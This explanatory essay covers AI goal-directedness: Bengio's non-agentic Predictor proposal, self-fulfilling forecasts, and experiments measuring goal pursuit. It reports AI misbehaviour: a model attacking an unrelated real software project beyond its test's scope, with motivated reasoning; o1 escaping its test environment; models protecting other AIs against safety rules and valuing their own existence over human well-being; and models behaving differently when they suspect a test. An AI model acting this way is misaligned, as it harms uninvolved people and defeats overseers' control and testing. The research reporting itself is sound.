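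Their definition of goal-directedness is narrower than the everyday one. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The preference is arbitrary in the sense that no evidence could establish it. A chess program may learn from data which moves lead to checkmate, but not that delivering checkmate is better than suffering it. By contrast, the evidence and the forecaster's starting assumptions determine the right probability of rain tomorrow.

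A spam filter shows how small the difference can be. Suppose that half of all emails with a certain wording are spam, and training scores the filter by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The filter then does best by giving these emails a 0.5 probability of being spam. If its designers count every spam email twice, the best answer rises to 2/3, even though the emails are the same. The filter now leans towards "spam" because its designers care more about missing spam than about flagging legitimate email.

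By this definition, a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals. The text determines which continuations are likely, so a model that gave extra probability to happy endings would predict less accurately. Developers usually add preferences later, through instruction training and reinforcement learning. The distinction is therefore fairly clear as a description of what training rewards, but a network may still have preferences that its training did not reward.

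The Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what causes what and weights them by how well they explain the data. An *inference machine* then uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Suppose fish died in a lake last summer. The world model gives a weight of 0.7 to the theory that fertilizer killed them and 0.3 to the theory that a rare heatwave did. If the probability that fish will die again next summer is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the inference machine's estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

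In the ideal case, each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Questions that assume something impossible are an exception. Their probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits equally well, and the design has to screen them out. The system also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.

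The design also separates what people say from what is true. Telling an ordinary language model to "only make true statements" does not guarantee that it will, because it learned from the writing of people who sometimes lie or make mistakes even when given that instruction. The Scientist AI instead treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and treats the sentence's truth as only one possible explanation of why they did.

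### The 2026 safety argument

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the proposal further. A *Predictor* now gives the probabilities, and an *Explainer* suggests statements that might help estimate them, as a sketch of a proof helps a mathematician judge whether a theorem is true. The data consist of labeled records, one of which says that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor can treat it as true that the website made this claim while giving the claim itself almost no probability.

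The main new requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which means developers must not reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor may still forecast those effects if asked. It is "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in those effects.

A Predictor could still become dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues focus on harms that would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and argue that very few possible Predictors would make them. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *R* × *C*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most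 one in a million.

These figures are only an illustration, and the safety argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not prove it. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be more common if training barely penalizes the errors that cause harm. The paper also describes requirements for a system that does not exist, and it gives no finished method for turning ordinary text into labeled records.

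*AI Safety* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as one safeguard among several. For example, if an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor could forecast its effects, while other parts of the system independently verified the patch and controlled what the agent could change.

### Adding a loop

Suppose a charity uses a forecaster to compare three drafts of a letter to a wealthy donor. The forecaster gives the drafts a 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 probability of winning a donation, and a short program reads these numbers and emails the third draft. Although the forecaster has no goals, the forecaster and the program together select an action for its expected result, as the sluice gate programs did.

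The program may also do things the charity never intended. Perhaps the third draft scores highest because it falsely says a children's hospital will close on Friday. An honest forecaster would correctly predict that the lie will work, and the program would send that draft. If the program also collected the donor's replies, generated new drafts and requested new forecasts, it would keep working towards the money when the donor hesitated.

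The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent in this way. It proposes using a second copy as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The 2026 version keeps all goals in the surrounding program, where people can inspect them, which is an advantage over a system whose goals are hidden among billions of learned numbers. An auditor could see that the charity's program maximizes donations and contains no rule against lying. But someone has to do the audit, and the guardrail only helps if the person running the program leaves it on.

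### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster could influence the world even without a program like the charity's. Suppose depositors trust a system that predicts bank runs. If it announces a 50 percent chance of a run on their bank, enough of them worry to make the chance 50 percent. If it announces 95 percent, more of them panic and the chance rises to 95 percent, so either forecast would be accurate.

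The table scores each forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero.

| Announced chance of a run | Score if there is a run | Score if there is no run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 95 percent | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

The expected score for the second forecast is 0.95 × −0.05 + 0.05 × −3.00, or about −0.20. Training that rewarded accuracy after the announcement would therefore favor announcing the run, although nobody wanted one. It would favor certainty rather than bank runs in particular, since announcing a 5 percent chance would also score about −0.20 if that forecast would prove accurate. This is why Bostrom worried that an oracle might make the world more predictable.

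Milder versions of this already occur. Branwen notes that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it is supposed to predict, and sometimes make the traffic worse.

Consequence-invariant training uses only a fixed set of past records, which removes the reward for causing a bank run. Users can also ask how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. This question has a single answer, but depositors will see the forecast, so it may not be the answer they need.

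The 2026 paper therefore also considers forecasts that would still be correct after their release. There may be several, as in the bank example, or none. Suppose the real chance is 80 percent unless the government guarantees deposits, which cuts it to 10 percent, and the government does this whenever the announced chance is above 50 percent. No announcement can then be accurate. In such cases, the program around the Predictor has to select what to release, using rules people have written and checked.

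This seems a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. Choosing between the 50 and 95 percent forecasts means deciding whether to make a bank run more likely, and people can at least make that decision openly. But the rule would be hard for a company to follow, because an ordinary way to improve a product is to measure how different versions perform in use and keep the best one. If the company did this with the public, it would be selecting for forecasts that make themselves come true, which the 2026 paper forbids.

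### Choosing what to find out

A system that only answers questions may still need to decide what to measure and what to compute. A doctor, for example, chooses each test in light of the last result instead of ordering every possible one. Branwen argues that this kind of choice makes learning much more efficient. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Neural networks also improve when they can concentrate their computation on the most relevant parts of the input. If knowledge depends on choices like these, a system with no agency may never become very knowledgeable.

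Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor doesn't have to make the choices. The surrounding program could search a database or run a simulation and pass on the results. In the 2026 version, any learned component that selects such actions should count as successful only if it improves the answer to the current question. That component has a limited aim, and the design keeps it separate from the Predictor.

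Even the aim of reducing uncertainty can lead a system to interfere with what it is estimating. Suppose a system must estimate how many fish will be in a pond tomorrow. It could take samples, or it could have someone drain the pond and confidently answer "zero". Both reduce uncertainty, but draining the pond forces the answer instead of finding it out. If the designers instead asked how many fish there would be if nobody interfered with the pond, draining it would no longer help. The 2025 paper similarly proposes excluding experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

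This reply shows that inquiry does not require open-ended goals, but not that a system built this way would learn as well as one trained by acting freely and seeing what happens. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent with tools to later work. They acknowledge that training the Predictor on the results of its actions would reintroduce the pressure they are trying to remove.

### Characters in the text

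Language models learn mostly from text written by people who pursue goals. To predict how a blackmail letter continues, a model has to represent what the blackmailer wants and how they might get it. The model need not want the money itself, just as a novelist need not want what a murderer in their book wants. But if a program carries out the character's decisions, the victim can be harmed whether or not the model wants anything. According to the 2025 paper, a model given a description of a goal will, without further training, produce text that resembles what a person with that goal might have written.

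Characters may also appear when nobody asks for them. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some puzzling behavior in current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs, which does not help with any task a user has given them. This explanation is not established, partly because developers have also trained these systems in ways that add preferences.

The Scientist AI is built to explain the blackmail letter rather than continue it. Its data record that a certain person wrote the letter on a certain date, and its task is to infer why, including what the writer wanted. Bengio and colleagues therefore do not want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, although they think experiments with one could be informative. They wrote in 2026 that a Predictor may contain models of malicious agents without being one,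 just as a detective can work out a burglar's plan without intending to steal anything.

But the paper also argues that a good Predictor would lose none of an ordinary language model's ability to predict text. Someone could ask it how likely each possible next word was in a message from the blackmailer, use those probabilities to pick one, and repeat until the message was complete. This would recreate the blackmailer character. The Predictor would be no more inclined to blackmail than before, but a short program would again be turning its predictions into actions.

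### People who act on the answers

A system without goals can do a great deal of harm if people misuse it. The 2025 paper's examples include a user who asks a Scientist AI how to design a biological weapon or write propaganda that will influence an election. An honest and accurate answer would give this user what they needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats misuse as a separate category of risk because the AI may work as its designers intended, and the harm comes from the person using it. With the AI's help, one person might do what used to require a team of experts.

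To limit misuse, the 2025 version of the proposal suggests withholding answers that a guardrail flags as too dangerous. The 2026 version's safety argument explicitly excludes misuse, along with harm from unintentional errors. For example, a Predictor trained on too little data might harm patients by underestimating a drug's side effects, even if it has no hidden goal.

Harm can also build up without anyone intending it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost meaningful influence over the future. A government that always followed an oracle's advice might eventually have no officials left who could tell when the advice was bad. A system without goals is less likely to work against people, but people can still use its answers badly.

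### The pressure to build agents

Even if systems without goals would be safer, companies may prefer to sell agents. Branwen gives the example of Google Maps, whose users want to reach their destination rather than get good advice about driving there. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, but later switched to reinforcement learning, which chooses recommendations based on the results they produce.

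Keeping a person in charge of the final step also takes time. Branwen points out that if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, making the software faster can at most double the system's speed. The human's share of the total delay therefore grows as AI improves. Suppose an analysis takes 30 days and a manager needs one more day to approve it. Removing the manager saves about 3 percent of the time. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour, removing the manager makes the process 25 times faster.

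Drexler thought competition would give organizations little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI. A company can wait a day before deciding whether to build a factory, even though it may have to make a trade within a second. His argument seems plausible when rivals also take their time, but less so if they begin to plan and act within hours.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. It also claims that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not developers intend this. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That case is evidence about systems that developers train to complete tasks, but it provides little evidence about a Predictor trained only on past records.

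By 2026, even the leading proposal for AI without goals allowed for agents. Bengio and colleagues considered the objection that competitors would overtake any system that could not act. Without disputing the demand for systems that act, they replied that a system built around the Predictor could search, run code and use other tools, provided that its goals stayed in the surrounding program. This may make the design easier to sell, but it also makes its safety in practice depend partly on whoever writes that program.

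Bengio and colleagues had already concluded in 2025 that technical measures would not be enough. They also called for laws, legal incentives and international treaties, because a company or country that gave up agents on its own could fall behind those that did not.

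## Measuring goal pursuit separately from capability in language models

A language model agent's goals are harder to read than those of the charity's program, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how far the agent pursues a goal it is given.

An agent's task scores are not enough to separate its goal pursuit from its capability. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest train to Lyon, and it books a ticket that costs ten euros too much. The agent may be unable to compare fares on several websites, or it may be able to but have stopped after the first. Success can be just as hard to interpret, since a strong agent may do well without using half of its abilities.

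### Towers of blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness (GD) as follows:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of capability − random performance)

Random performance is the average result of choosing actions at random. A model scores 0 if it does no better than that, and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

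Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and a random choice of blocks gives 12 cm on average.

| Model | Actual tower | Possible with its abilities | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 15 cm | 17 cm | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| Weaker | 14.5 cm | 14.5 cm | 2.5 / 2.5 = 1 |

The stronger model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it could have done better and the weaker model could not.

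To use the formula, researchers need to know what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model types commands, such as measuring or stacking a block, and the program returns the result. Measurements have a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, but the model can take any number of them. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

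The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model could have achieved. If the model's real towers are shorter, it did not fully use its ability to measure.

They used the same approach for four tasks:

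| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite interference | The same, plus building a specified pair of towers |
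| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The interference was a 20 percent chance that the program would replace an action with a random one, and a 20 percent chance that it would add an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was small enough to be due to chance. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

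The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance in both directions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which pair to build, so they scored lower for goal-directedness. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the formula measures something fairly stable about them.

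One objection is that combining several jobs is itself an ability, so a model that can do each job separately may fail at the whole task even when it is trying. Everitt and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models perform worse as the text they are working with gets longer. They had the Gemini models do the separate jobs one after another in a single long conversation, and the models still generally did better than on the whole task. They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement doesn't teach a model to measure blocks, so the model probably fell short partly because it did not use ability it had. But encouragement closed only part of the gap, and difficulty in combining jobs could explain some of the rest.

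A low score also does not show that a model has no goals, because the formula covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, so a model that measures each block once could be trading accuracy for speed.

All eight models are now old, and their scores may be a poor guide to their successors. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these were hard to test systematically because they often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

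### Finding a way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it navigated mazes drawn as grids of text. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. If the model had only learned habits such as "go right", these changes should have worsened its performance.

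The researchers then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a locked door in its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

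A model may also make a wrong move while pursuing the goal because it represents the maze incorrectly. To check how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained probes like those in the Othello experiment on its internal activity. The probes identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but were much less reliable at identifying walls.

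On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probes had decoded. This suggests that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than from not pursuing the goal. But the decoded maze fit the model's moves slightly less well overall, with about 83 percent of them being the best available in the decoded maze, compared with about 87 percent in the real one. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, although this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

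The model's internal activity also contained some information about its next moves. After the model finished reasoning, a probe predicted its next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted all of its next five moves 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Someone who knew that the model often kept going in the same direction would also beat these baselines, so the results are better evidence of a rough plan than of a detailed one.

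In the Othello experiment, editing the encoded board changed the network's moves. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the decoded maps and plans cause the model's behavior.

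### Which goal the behavior fits

When the model picked up useless keys, it may have been pursuing only the goal square and occasionally got distracted, or it may also have been pursuing keys, though more weakly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavior can never completely settle such questions. If a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now, or only want to claim it for later. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for something else, but can always describe the goal more finely.

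Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which behavior doesn't reveal whether an agent is pursuing a goal. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may do exactly the same things. They accept that the method used by Everitt and colleagues could, in theory, handle some of these cases because it accounts for what the agent is able to do. But they conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

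The objection weakens the block experiments less than broader claims about a model's goals. Everitt and colleagues chose the goal themselves and measured only how much of its ability the model used to pursue it. The objection matters more for predicting behavior in new situations, as with the descriptions of what Deep Blue wanted. An agent that aims to finish a job may behave just like one that aims to finish it without harming anyone, until harming someone would help finish the job.

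Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system avoids the problem. Different systems, or different parts of one system, could pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes like those in the maze study, because they read a network's activity while it is working on a task, not its raw weights.

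### Reading attitudes from internal activity

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about examining a system's internal mechanisms. *Propositional interpretability* means using those mechanisms to work out the system's *propositional attitudes*, which are stances towards something that could be true or false, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain.

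Researchers can find patterns in language models that correspond to particular concepts. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, the model began to talk about the bridge constantly. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to identify a system's goals. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the complete proposition is not enough, because a system that represents a war breaking out may be predicting the war, supposing it for the sake of argument, or trying to start it.

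The ideal would be what Chalmers calls *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. No current method can produce such a log for a language model, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

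Existing methods are also better at finding beliefs than goals. To train a probe, researchers need examples with known answers. They can check whether there is a black piece on a given square of an Othello board, but they have no independent record of what a model is aiming at. Models that reason in writing state some of their goals, but this is an unreliable record. Experiments have found that written reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves a lot out.

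The project does not depend on whether machines have minds. Chalmers proposes a broader category of attitudes that requires neither consciousness nor understanding, and that even a thermostat could have. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how finely to specify a goal, which this category does not settle, but a log that showed whether a system was predicting a war or trying to start one would be useful even without finer detail.

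### Stated preferences

Another approach is to ask models what they prefer and check whether their answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each pair several times in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

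Larger models had more definite preferences, and their choices were easier to describe by assigning a single utility to each outcome. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Choosing at random would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that the values are more than biases repeated from the training data. Developers probably didn't want some of these values, such as placing a model's own existence above human well-being.

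These findings are evidence against the idea that a model's preferences are just noise, and they weaken one objection to applying Gallow's and Tarsney's results about power to such models. But a model could have a consistent ranking without having a goal, just as a person could consistently rank 500 holiday destinations with no plans to travel. To find out whether the ranking guides what a model does, researchers would have to give it chances to act on the ranking, ideally when doing so would make it do worse at its assigned task.

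### Systematic and random failures

If a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

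| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

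Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. On easy questions, their mistakes were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would ease worries about long-term planning that leads to power-seeking. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² drops from 4 to 2 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Averaging many answers reduces variance but not bias. If the correct answer is 100, an even mix of 90s and 110s averages to 100, while answers that are all 110 still average to 110. The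 researchers found that combining several attempts made models less incoherent, though averaging can't correct an action like deleting a file.

The measure also compares a model's outputs only with the result the researchers wanted, so a system that pursued a hidden goal by varied means could look incoherent on these tests. For example, a burglar who tries a different window of the same house every night is unpredictable in his choice of window, but consistent in his goal.

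These results are compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to short questions, whereas the incoherence was worst when models had to reason or act for a long time. A model could have consistent preferences and still act on them incoherently over a long task.

### When knowledge does not change the action

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went much too far in pursuing a task set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside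 the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with a simulator without internet access. They started from the model's summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

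The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The model could therefore change its actions in response to its summary, but mostly because of an instruction, not because of facts that should have led it to the same decision.

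These replays show that a model's correct answer to a question is poor evidence that the same knowledge will guide what it does. They do not show that the model considered the harm each time and went ahead anyway. A driver who is speeding may be able to state the limit when asked, but not be thinking about it at the time. Depending on which model Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The researchers suggest that training models to behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of the training.

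Forgetfulness doesn't explain everything, however, because Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favored the maintainer being simulated, whereas random mistakes would probably have gone both ways. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue with its task.

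The attack was a means of completing the model's assigned task, so the results fit a system that pursues its task strongly and gives too little weight to other people. They also fit a less orderly mixture of habits from training, and the replays are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between words and actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test of its behavior, which may partly explain why.

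The models were in a simulation, and a model that suspected this might attack without being willing to harm a real person. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still advise testers to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even when people are using them for real work.
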